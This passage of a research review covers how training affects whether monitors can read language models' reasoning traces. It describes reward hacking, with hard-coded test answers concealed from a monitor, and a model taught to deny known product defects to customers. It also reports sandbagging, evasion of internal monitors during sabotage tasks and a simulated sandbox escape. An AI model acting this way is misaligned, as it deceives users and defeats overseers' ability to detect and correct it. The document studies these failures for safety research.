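| Llama, log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.21 | 299 |
| Llama, fine-tuning without a trace | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.63 | 5 |
| Qwen, before | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.92 | 222 |
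| Qwen, exact-match check | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.25 | 452 |
| Qwen, probability | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.85 | 429 |
| Qwen, log-probability | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.55 | 381 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning without a trace | 18.3 | 12.0 | 1.99 | 5 |

The log-probability reward matched ordinary reinforcement learning with greedy decoding. With sampling, it scored about 7 points lower on Llama and 11 points lower on Qwen, but its perplexity was far better.

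A simple case shows how all three can be true. Suppose that, after a certain kind of trace, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A plain probability reward is highest when the model always answers A, which makes it right 60% of the time. A log-probability reward is highest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, because it penalizes ruling out an answer that may be correct. With those probabilities, greedy decoding still picks A and is right 60% of the time, but sampling sometimes picks B and is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The Meta researchers think this difference between greedy decoding and sampling explains why *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, which they say used sampled answers, reported weak results for log-probability on MATH.

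Traces under the log-probability reward became shorter at first and then grew back, while traces under the plain probability reward and the exact-match check did not shrink in this way. On MATH, the log-probability traces ended somewhat shorter than those from ordinary reinforcement learning. On DeepScaleR, they ended longer for both Llama (437 tokens compared with 295) and Qwen (533 compared with 454). The log-probability reward therefore does not generally leave a model with short traces.

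The trace also clearly helps on these problems. Llama solved 43% of the MATH problems after training with a trace and 14% after training without one, so any reward that depended on the right answer would have been much lower without the trace.

### Long answers

For long answers, the researchers used four traces per question. They could not automatically check whether a proof was correct or a response was good, so they measured only how well each model predicted the reference text. The table gives the average trace length in tokens, again including formatting.

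| Model and dataset | Before | Log-probability | Average token probability | JEPO | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 474 | 9 | 9 | 34 | 470 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 226 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 225 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 134 | 14 | 9 | 15 | 59 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 84 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 17 |

Qwen's traces on NuminaProof were essentially empty, since formatting alone takes about 5 tokens. The proof traces kept their length under the plain probability reward only because the models learned almost nothing from it. On Alpaca, even this reward shortened the traces, perhaps because some reference responses are short enough to give a usable signal.

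The models with almost empty traces performed the same as models that had never used a trace. Llama's perplexity on the proofs fell from 3.62 to 3.04 and Qwen's from 3.27 to 2.77, both with the log-probability reward and with supervised fine-tuning. The log-probability method had become supervised fine-tuning because there was nothing left in the trace to reinforce.

Another result in the study also suggests that the remaining text did not help the model predict the proofs. The researchers estimated the log-probability of each proof after a single trace, and again after averaging its probability over 32 traces. By Jensen's inequality, the second estimate would be higher if some traces helped more than others. For Llama trained on log-probability, the two estimates were identical to four decimal places, at −1.1124 per token. On MATH, where the traces survived, averaging over 32 traces raised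 the estimate from −0.79 to −0.68.

### Why the traces shrank

The Meta researchers say they can't fully explain the decline, but they found what probably starts it. Before training, they had Llama write 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions and measured how trace length correlated with the log-probability of the reference answer. On both MATH and NuminaProof, the answer to a given question tended to be less probable after longer traces. The training method compares traces only with others for the same question, so it would have favoured shorter ones from the first update.

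Pooling the traces from all the NuminaProof questions hid this effect and produced a very slight positive correlation. This can happen if, for example, the model writes longer traces for theorems whose proofs are easier to predict. With plain probability as the reward on MATH, the correlation within each question was slightly positive, which fits the lack of an early dip under that reward.

The starting models also predicted the reference answer better when it directly followed the question than when one of their own traces came in between, so deleting the trace was an easy way to raise the reward. The models may not have been used to writing a long answer after a long trace, or the trace may have put too much distance between the question and the answer.

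This explains the initial drop, but not why traces later recovered on short answers and stayed empty on long ones. One hypothesis involves credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. A trace of 400 tokens contains 400 choices but gets only one score, so it takes more training to identify which choices helped than it would with a trace of 10 tokens. Short traces would then do better at first, and long ones would catch up as training continued. The researchers see two problems with this hypothesis. It does not explain why plain probability causes no dip on short answers, and if it were right, forcing the model to keep writing should eventually help, which did not happen in their runs.

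Their other hypothesis is that the model reasons internally while it writes a long answer. Each new token gives the network another pass through its layers, which can use the results of internal computation at earlier tokens. An answer such as "12" provides very few passes, so the model needs a trace to work in. A proof of several hundred tokens might provide enough. The researchers suggest testing answers of intermediate length to see whether the trace disappears at some point, but they did not do so or examine the models' internal activity.

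The way the reward works also suggests a simpler explanation. A proof is itself written reasoning, and when a reference proof is scored, the model predicts each token with all the earlier, correct tokens in view. If the proof that √2 is irrational begins by supposing that √2 = a/b in lowest terms, that line already reveals the method, and a trace could help mainly with predicting the opening. The model could do without the trace even if it did no hidden reasoning, because the reference text supplies most of the steps. Long answers that contain no reasoning, such as a large table of results, could help separate the two explanations. If length alone makes the trace unnecessary, the trace should vanish for those answers too.

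### Attempts to keep the trace

The researchers tried three ways to prevent the decline. The simplest was to add a KL penalty, which the main long-answer runs did not have.

They also tried penalizing traces for each token they fell short of a minimum length, with minimums between 100 and 500 tokens. They set the penalty to roughly cancel the reward the model had gained by shortening its traces over the first 40 updates. For instance, if the reward had risen by 20 while the traces lost 400 tokens, the penalty would be 0.05 per missing token.

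Both changes kept the traces longer, but the models then predicted the reference answers less well. The length penalty also counts words whether or not they contribute to the reasoning, so a model could satisfy it with filler, and the longer trace would not necessarily give a monitor more information.

A third approach, called a warm start, addressed the starting model's difficulty with answering after a trace. The researchers had the original Llama model write traces for the NuminaProof questions, then fine-tuned it to produce the reference proof after each trace, without training it on the traces themselves. They then applied reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model. Its traces still shrank, but they settled at around 100 to 200 tokens instead of about 5. The perplexity of the proofs ended close to that of supervised fine-tuning but no lower, so the traces gave the model no measurable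 advantage.

The main contrary result comes from *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, where, according to the Meta team, JEPO eventually outperformed supervised fine-tuning on long answers, with about ten times as much training, larger batches and a lower learning rate. If the model beats fine-tuning that uses no trace, its traces are presumably helping. The near-empty traces in the Meta study may therefore be an early stage that longer training would reverse, like the brief dip on MATH. The Meta researchers accept that possibility, but point out that training on long answers would then take much more compute than training on short ones.

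### What an empty trace means for a monitor

A monitor can't determine how the model arrived at its answer from nine tokens, about half of them formatting. If a developer relied on long written reasoning to catch bad intentions, this training would remove that safeguard. The loss would at least be easy to notice, since developers can measure trace length without special tools. It is much harder to detect when a trace stays long but stops reflecting the model's computation.

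The experiment does not show that hidden reasoning replaced written reasoning. The original traces made the reference proofs less probable, so training may have only removed text that made the proofs harder to predict. The final models predicted proofs no better than models fine-tuned without a trace, which gives no reason to think that useful reasoning had become hidden. The tasks also involved nothing to conceal. Because the researchers scored only the reference text, the results do not show whether the models could write valid proofs themselves, with or without a trace.

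Korbak and colleagues argue that models keep their reasoning in the text on hard tasks because they need it there, and the contrast between the datasets gives this argument some support. Training with the likelihood reward preserved written reasoning on MATH, where it tripled Llama's accuracy, but removed it on the proofs, where it did not help. Before training on a new task, a developer could try to predict the outcome by checking whether the reference answers are more probable with a trace or without one. The early dip on MATH suggests that this check would be only a rough guide, because traces can hurt at first and help later.

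Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model's no-CoT capability, meaning what it can solve without writing out its reasoning. If a more capable model can solve MATH problems this way, a likelihood reward provides less incentive to preserve its traces on those problems. The model could then reason silently on tasks where monitors can currently read a written trace.

### How much models can do without writing

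Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task models can complete without written reasoning. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. The horizon for frontier models has doubled roughly once a year since 2019.

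That is slower than progress with a trace. An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days, about half as long, on software tasks where models could write out their reasoning. Redwood Research explains that the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most later gains came from reasoning in text rather than from more reasoning within a single pass through the network. This is fairly encouraging for monitoring, because the most capable models have come to depend more on reasoning that a monitor can read.

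The silent horizon is still growing. Its growth rate is uncertain, but even the slow end of the 95% confidence interval implies a horizon of almost ten minutes by 2030. The trend held when the researchers changed the mix of benchmarks or left out any single model, and doubling times for separate subjects ranged from 246 to 387 days. A horizon of a few minutes would be too short for a long, complicated plan, but it might be long enough for a model to decide to cheat on a test or leave something out of a report.

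To find the causes of this growth, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect no-CoT capability (how well a model reasons without a trace) and CoT controllability (how well it can control what it writes in its trace). Base models with lower perplexity and models with certain architectural changes were better at reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could instead increase controllability.

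The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. But OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write down its reasoning, and a model that can control its trace may not tend to hide anything in it.

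### Perplexity in pretraining and likelihood as a reward

The Meta and OpenAI studies use perplexity to measure different things. In the Meta study, it measures how well a model predicts a reference answer after a question and a reasoning trace. In the OpenAI study, it measures how well a base model predicts ordinary text before any reinforcement learning.

The training also differs. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token of existing text and writes no trace of its own. Any reasoning that would improve a prediction has to happen inside the network, so it makes sense that better prediction goes with more silent reasoning. With a likelihood reward, the model writes a trace before the answer is scored, so a better trace can raise the reward. The two kinds of training are the same only when the trace z is empty. The reward log p(y ∣ x, z) then depends only on the question x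 and the answer y, and raising it is ordinary next-token training on the answer. OpenAI's finding is therefore not evidence that likelihood rewards empty a model's traces, nor does the Meta result provide evidence that pretraining makes models harder to monitor.

Low perplexity is also different from the confidence that Intuitor and RENT reward. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.97, but the text continues with a different token, which it gave 0.01. The model's entropy at that position is low, but its perplexity is 100. Perplexity falls only when the model predicts the actual text better, whereas entropy falls whenever it becomes more certain, even of the wrong token.

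*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post from December 2026, argues that improvements in perplexity consistently increase what models can do without a written reasoning trace (their no-CoT capability). If so, the standard pretraining objective makes monitoring harder even if nobody rewards the trace. The post presents evidence of a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and the no-CoT capability of the finished models built on them. The correlation alone doesn't show that perplexity is the cause, because base models with lower perplexity usually also have more parameters and more training data. A reliable correlation may still be enough for a developer who only wants an early warning.

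Architecture can also weaken monitoring. draganover cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers several times before writing a token. Looping partly removes the need to write out a long series of dependent steps. Two models with equal perplexity could therefore differ in how much reasoning they can do without writing it down.

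Perplexity has attracted attention partly because OpenAI began to publish it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using it to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a better predictor of a very large body of data, and considers progress at this central to understanding advances in AI. draganover wants every leading developer to follow OpenAI in publishing how perplexity relates to the no-CoT time horizon of its models.

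Perplexity scores would be hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that they depend on the training data and on the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. If a model gives a word a probability of 0.25 as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If another tokenizer splits the word into two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the word's total probability is still 0.25, but the perplexity per token is 2.

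In OpenAI's own figures, perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then improved substantially up to GPT-6.2. The flat period fits Redwood Research's explanation that progress after GPT-4 came mostly from written reasoning. If the recent improvement is real and perplexity is linked to silent reasoning, capability without a chain of thought may now be growing faster than Redwood's trend, which ends at GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. He notes that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of held-out text, but doubts that this explains the pattern.

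Even an accurate perplexity score for a base model can't show how the model was later trained. A developer could train two copies of one base model, one with a likelihood reward on long proofs and the other with a reward for short, checkable answers. Both would have the same base-model perplexity, but one might write nine tokens before it answers and the other several hundred.

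## What monitorability tests show after reinforcement learning

Monitorability tests measure how much a monitor can learn from a trace, whereas a token count shows only whether there is anything to read. Researchers set up tasks in which they can independently establish what influenced the model or what it did, then check whether a monitor can work out the same thing from the trace. OpenAI and a group at Harvard have run such tests on models at successive stages of reinforcement learning. Neither is known to have used a confidence reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about the effects of such rewards.

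### Three kinds of test

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the company's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 evaluations of three types.

In an intervention test, researchers change part of the prompt, for example by adding that a Stanford professor favours answer B, and check whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. A process test uses a problem with only a few valid solutions. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to use the trace to predict a measurable property of the model's output, such as whether its code cheats.

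Outcome-property tests come closest to measuring what a developer wants from a monitor. A model that mentions a professor's hint may not be as open about cheating.

None of these tests requires a completely faithful trace. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips writing "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication. The trace is incomplete, but a monitor that can work out 2 × 2 can still follow it. A low score alone does not show whether the trace lacks the relevant information or the monitor cannot interpret it.

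### The g-mean² score

OpenAI scores a monitor with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags a case that has the property, and the true negative rate is how often it clears a case that doesn't. Suppose a hint influenced 50 of 100 traces. If the monitor flags 40 of those 50 and clears 45 of the other 50, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged every trace would score zero, and one that flagged half of them at random would score 0.25.

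Intervention tests need a correction because the model might have given the hinted answer without the hint, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* gives the calculation. If the model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 80% with it, the hint accounts for (80 − 20)/80, or 75%, of those answers. A monitor that flags 75% of them therefore has a corrected true positive rate of 1, and one that flags 60% has a rate of 0.60/0.75 = 0.8.

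The true negative rate combines two groups of traces, those written without the hint and those in which the model saw the hint but answered differently. If the monitor clears 100% of the first group and 81% of the second, the combined rate is the square root of 1 × 0.81, or 0.9, and the score is again 0.72.

With this correction, random guessing scores higher when hints have a weaker effect. If a hint accounts for only half of the hinted answers, a monitor that flags half of the traces at random gets a corrected true positive rate of 1 and a score of 0.5. Reinforcement learning can change how often a model follows hints, so the model's score may rise or fall even if its traces are just as informative as before.

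### OpenAI's training runs

OpenAI measured monitorability during two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and changed little afterwards. OpenAI cautions that these are only two data points and that much larger runs could still reduce it. For instance, a model might learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low rewards, even if nothing scores its chain of thought directly.

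Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, a monitor did much better with the trace than with only the model's actions and final output. Monitorability scores were generally good, but they were very low on a test of sycophancy based on people's accounts of their own conduct.

To study how model size affects monitorability, OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave each the same reinforcement learning tasks. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of capability from using the smaller model a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

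OpenAI's finding on length may not count against confidence rewards, even though these can make responses much shorter. OpenAI varied how long finished models reasoned, which is different from training a model to write less. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* varied the length limit during training and found the opposite. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average monitorability fell from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192. The researchers suggest that the longer limits encouraged rambling, redundant reasoning. A confidence reward might therefore do no harm if it removed only redundant text, but it would leave the monitor with less evidence if it also removed the explanation of a decision.

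### Noise in the later stages

In one of OpenAI's tests, monitorability seemed to fall late in training. The test measured sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by giving the model a reason to hide what it knew. Guan and colleagues later found that the decline came from how they selected questions.

By that stage, the model had almost stopped sandbagging. The researchers sampled 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without it, and kept every question where the intervention appeared to increase sandbagging. Even when an intervention has no effect, chance differences make it look effective on many questions. The monitor then correctly finds no sign of sandbagging in the traces, but this counts as a failure in the score.

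To fix this, Guan and colleagues split the responses to each question. They use 18 of the 30 from each condition to decide whether the effect is large enough to count, and calculate the score from the other 12. A question can still pass by chance, but the responses that let it pass no longer inflate the estimated effect. From about step 600 of the run, fewer than 10% of the questions passed, so they no longer report a score for those steps.

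The same problem could affect the Harvard study, which predates this correction. It sampled only four responses per question with a hint and kept every question where the hint appeared to have a positive effect. If a hint has no effect and the model gives the hinted answer a quarter of the time, comparing four responses with the hint to four without it will show an apparent increase about 34% of the time. However, the study excluded whole tests with an average effect below 5%, which removes the worst cases.

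### Early gains from verifiable rewards

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports that monitorability often improves early in training although nothing rewards it. The Harvard researchers used GRPO to train two models that already wrote long reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, with rewards for correct answers and a small reward for the right format. The training data covered mathematics, programming, science and instruction following, where software checks whether a response meets stated requirements.

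Most of the tests added a misleading hint to a question. The hints included a quote from a professor, what looked like leaked grading code, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. A separate 32-billion-parameter model read the reasoning traces and judged whether the hint had influenced the tested model's answer.

The table shows the change in g-mean², averaged over both models. The early gain is the best score in the first 300 updates minus the starting score. The later gain is measured from that early peak.

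| Training data | Early gain (updates 0–300) | Later gain (updates 300–800) |
|---|---|---|
| All four subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Choosing the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the early gains, but it is less likely to explain the differences between datasets. Training on science made Qwen3-4B slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on programming and sandbagging tests. Instruction-following data helped even when it came last. After 600 updates on the other three subjects, another 600 on instruction following brought Qwen3-4B to a peak monitorability score of 0.639, compared with 0.542 for training without instruction-following data. For the smaller model,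 the peaks were 0.566 and 0.420. These runs were longer than the others, but the gains later in training were small in the table, which suggests that extra training alone would not explain the difference.

Performance and monitorability were only weakly related, and the direction of the relationship varied between models and subjects. For example, training only on instruction following made the smaller model easier to monitor but considerably worse at its tasks.

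Sullivan and Koller are more pessimistic about the trade-off. They prove that limiting how far a model's language drifts also limits its expected reward, and suggest that frontier developers cannot improve monitorability during this kind of training without hurting performance. The Harvard results show that monitorability and performance can improve together, at least early on and in small models. The proof concerns distance from human language in general, while g-mean² measures whether a monitor can detect one particular influence, so a trace could drift a long way and still reveal a hint.

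Models were less monitorable when they were trained or tested on harder questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average monitorability was 0.21 after training on mathematics problems it had solved at most half the time, and 0.39 after training on easier ones. On mathematics tests, the figures were 0.06 and 0.45. These results need not contradict Korbak and colleagues' argument that hard tasks force models to write out their reasoning, because a model that cannot solve a problem may avoid the task by adopting a hinted answer without explaining why.

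### Falling entropy

The Harvard researchers link the gains in monitorability to falling entropy. Checkpoints with lower average token entropy on ordinary questions were usually more monitorable, with a correlation of about −0.82 for the smaller model on medical questions. The researchers suggest that the model may have settled on fewer patterns of reasoning, which are easier to follow.

This is a problem for the simple claim that more confident traces are harder to monitor. It also fits their result on difficult problems, where the model rarely found a correct answer to reinforce. They suggest that it therefore never settled on consistent patterns.

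However, the correlation does not show that lower entropy improved monitoring. Entropy tends to fall during training, so anything else that improves over the same updates will correlate with it. The result may also not apply to confidence rewards, which lower entropy even when every response is wrong. On the hard problems in this study, such a reward would still have lowered entropy, but the resulting traces would not necessarily have revealed more.

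The sharpening formula gives a rough estimate of how confidence training might change how often a model mentions hints. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 70% of the traces that the hint influenced. If mentioning it were a single choice, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them would raise the share to 84%. A starting share of 30% would fall to 16%. Confidence training could therefore push the share further from 50%, in whichever direction the model already leans. No experiment has tested this prediction, and a real trace involves many choices that affect one another.

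Another result raises doubts about what the higher scores mean. The researchers measured attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when it computes new ones. In the more monitorable checkpoints, the reasoning and the answer both drew more on the prompt, but the answer drew less on the reasoning. The researchers warn of a "false sense of monitorability". A model might repeat the hint from the prompt, which is what the monitor looks for, while its answer depends little on the rest of the reasoning.

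The researchers checked this by changing the conclusion at the end of a trace and seeing whether the model's answer changed too. On most tasks, Qwen3-4B's answers followed the altered traces more closely as monitorability rose. For the smaller model, the two measures agreed well on mathematics but less consistently on other tasks. The gains therefore seem to reflect how Qwen3-4B actually uses its traces, though the researchers call for more work on how robust the measure is.

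### Frontier models in late 2026

More recent tests of the most capable models show monitorability getting worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on models before release. Some of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening faster than the institute expected.

The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives some of the institute's figures. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, but they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this without being told.

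Another AISI experiment tested whether models could escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. It had access only to the model's actions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trace would have revealed the undetected escapes.

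OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning trace and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's finding that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths. Shorter responses alone therefore do not explain the decline.

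When prompted to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, which suggests Astra may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, but a model that behaves better in tests can still be harder to catch when it misbehaves.

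Nobody has traced either set of findings to confidence rewards. OpenAI's November study links reinforcement learning to greater control over the trace. Reinforcement learning can include confidence rewards, but this does not mean Astra's developers used them. Nobody has established that Astra's looped architecture is a cause either. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about the architecture's effect on Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

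### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have measured monitorability or faithfulness before and after training on a confidence reward. Researchers have begun to compare other training pressures. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, for example, *Reasoning under Pressure* (MacDermott et al., 2025) studied length penalties and KL regularization. The closest work to a direct test is *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), which rewards traces for being informative about the model's output rather than for confidence.

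The existing results are hard to apply to confidence rewards because the Harvard study rewarded answers and format, while Intuitor and RENT score every token of the trace. A model trained with a verifiable reward can mention a hint in unusual words or express doubt about it without losing reward, if its answer is right. Under a confidence reward on the whole response, the same sentence could lower the score. The Harvard models had also learned to write long traces before this training, whereas many experiments with confidence rewards started with base models that were still learning to answer in the right format.

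Researchers could test this directly with a small model. They could train two copies on the same questions, one with self-certainty as the reward and the other with answer keys, and compare checkpoints with similar accuracy. Guan and colleagues have released most of OpenAI's test datasets and the code for g-mean², so much of what the test requires is already available. Ideally, the test would include both a model that usually mentions hints and one that usually does not, since sharpening might make the first mention them more often and the second less often.

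The researchers would also need to report how often each model followed the hints. Training on confidence might make a model stick to its first answer, leaving few reasoning traces influenced by the hints for a monitor to find. Without the kind of filtering that Guan and colleagues introduced, the low number of detections could be mistaken for concealment.

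## Whether probability-based rewards can make reasoning easier to monitor

A reward can use a model's own probabilities without favouring confident text. Low entropy may also be harmless by itself, since *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that monitorability tended to rise as entropy fell. What the reward measures may matter more. A confidence reward averaged over a trace measures how predictable each token is, not how much the trace reveals about what the model will do. Bakker and Anwar's reward instead measures how much the trace helps to predict the model's output. It also comes from the model's own probabilities, runs on GRPO and needs no answer key, so it tests whether using those probabilities is enough to damage a trace.

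### Scoring what a trace reveals

Let x be the prompt, z the trace and o the output that follows, such as an answer or a program. The conditional mutual information between output and trace is the average amount by which the trace reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals:

I(O; Z ∣ X) = H(O ∣ X) − H(O ∣ X, Z)

H(O ∣ X) is the output's average entropy given the prompt alone, and H(O ∣ X, Z) is its average entropy given the trace as well. The difference equals the average of log p(o ∣ x, z) − log p(o ∣ x), which suggests a score for each response. The obstacle is p(o ∣ x), a sum over every trace the model could write. GRPO already samples n responses to each prompt, so Bakker and Anwar average over those n traces instead:

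rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [log p(oᵢ ∣ x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ ∣ x, zₖ))]

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output. A response scores well if its output is more probable after its own trace than after the group's traces on average.

Suppose a model writes four programs for the same task, and each program either solves the task properly or hard-codes the answers to the visible tests. To keep the arithmetic simple, count each program as one token:

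| Trace | Probability of a proper solution | Probability of hard-coding | Program written | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans a proper solution | 0.9 | 0.1 | Proper | log(0.9/0.5) = +0.59 |
| Plans to hard-code the answers | 0.1 | 0.9 | Hard-coded | log(0.9/0.5) = +0.59 |
| Generic remarks about working carefully | 0.5 | 0.5 | Proper | log(0.5/0.5) = 0 |
| Generic remarks about working carefully | 0.5 | 0.5 | Hard-coded | log(0.5/0.5) = 0 |

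The generic traces get zero reward, however fluent they are. If the model had planned a proper solution and then hard-coded the answers, its reward would have been log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. But an open plan to cheat scores as highly as a plan to do the work, so the reward encourages openness but not good behaviour.

A model that gave the same output every time could have a perfect confidence score, but its mutual information would be zero because the trace would have no uncertainty to remove. A reward based on mutual information would therefore give no credit for the collapse that He and colleagues saw under confidence rewards.

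### Keeping the meaning of a trace fixed

A model could also raise mutual information by giving old phrases new meanings. To discourage this, Bakker and Anwar limit how far the outputs that follow a given trace can move from those of the starting model. They measure the change with the χ² divergence, Σ (p − q)²/q, where p is the new probability of each output and q is the old one. If a trace used to lead to a proper solution 90% of the time and to hard-coding 10% of the time, a shift to 80% and 20% has a divergence of 0.11, while a shift to 10% and 90% has a divergence of 7.1. In their experiments, they set limits between 0.2 and 1, with a penalty that grows whenever the model exceeds its limit.

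The method also caps each group's rewards at the 75th percentile, so that training concentrates on the least informative traces. In every comparison, this produced more monitorable traces than rewarding average mutual information did.

Because the model still controls which traces it writes, one that cheats secretly can earn more reward in two ways. It can keep cheating but disclose it in the trace, which Bakker and Anwar call revelation, or it can switch to ordinary reasoning followed by honest work, which they call replacement. The reward favours neither, so the outcome depends on which behaviour the starting model can reach more easily.

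### Models with damaged traces

Three experiments began with models whose traces had become less informative. In one, Bakker and Anwar trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, then applied the mutual-information reward. A judge model scored legibility and coverage from 0 to 4, as Emmons and colleagues do. The table gives the geometric mean of the two scores, with the median trace length in tokens in brackets. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

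| Test | Original model | 100 steps of shortening | 200 steps of shortening | 200 steps, then mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.794 (881) | 3.617 (367) | 3.480 (261) | 3.657 (384) |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 (258) | 3.910 (115) | 3.872 (89) | 3.908 (119) |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 3.869 (2,646) | 3.734 (1,583) | 3.628 (1,255) | 3.685 (1,637) |

On GPQA-Diamond, the reward recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings. However, stopping the shortening earlier, at 100 steps, would have had much the same effect. The traces from that point were about as long as the recovered ones and scored almost as well on GPQA-Diamond, the same on MMLU-Pro and better on AIME. Accuracy also recovered only in part. On AIME, it fell from 77.9% to 58.8% during shortening and rose to 64.2% afterwards.

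The next experiment gives stronger evidence, because trace length was not the main problem. Bakker and Anwar trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on simple Python problems, with rewards for passing the visible tests and for evading a monitor that read its trace. The model learned to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and to conceal this. They then trained it on mutual information, with no reward for passing tests or satisfying the monitor:

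| Measure (%) | Before | Mutual information alone | With the χ² limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3 | 10.7 | 26.6 |
| Programs that pass all tests | 11.2 | 20.7 | 48.6 |
| Cheating programs the monitor flags | 1.4 | 54.5 | 37.4 |
| Other programs the monitor flags | 2.9 | 20.1 | 3.9 |

With the limit, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all responses to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed almost two-thirds of the cheating that remained. Without the limit, the monitor caught more but raised many false alarms, and the model often wrote programs that were simply wrong.

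To find out what had changed, Bakker and Anwar gave the retrained model's traces to the original cheating model and had it write the programs. It solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% after its own traces. The retrained model solved 48.2% after the same traces. Training had therefore changed the model's traces far more than the programs it wrote after a given trace. The original model could already write correct programs after honest reasoning, which is consistent with replacement.

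The third model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered customers' questions about a fictional company's products. Training on invented company documents had taught it to conceal known defects. Further documents described a monitor that looked for reasoning about concealment, and the model's traces became evasive. In one trace, it reasoned that the public answer was no because no public advisory existed, although its internal data confirmed the defect.

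After 700 steps of training on mutual information with the χ² limit, the model denied 24.5% of the defects, down from 55.6%. The monitor caught 93.1% of the denials, up from 39.5%. The denial rate varied widely between runs and had risen from 14.1% at step 500, so the change in behaviour was less stable than the gain in detection. Without the limit, the model stopped denying defects altogether.

### Ordinary models

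Bakker and Anwar also trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose traces nobody had deliberately damaged. They used three collections of harmful requests and had monitors predict, from part of a trace, whether the response would be safe. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity instead of its text. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, so guessing scores 50%.

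| Requests | GPT-4.1-nano monitor | Qwen3.5-35B monitor | Probe | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
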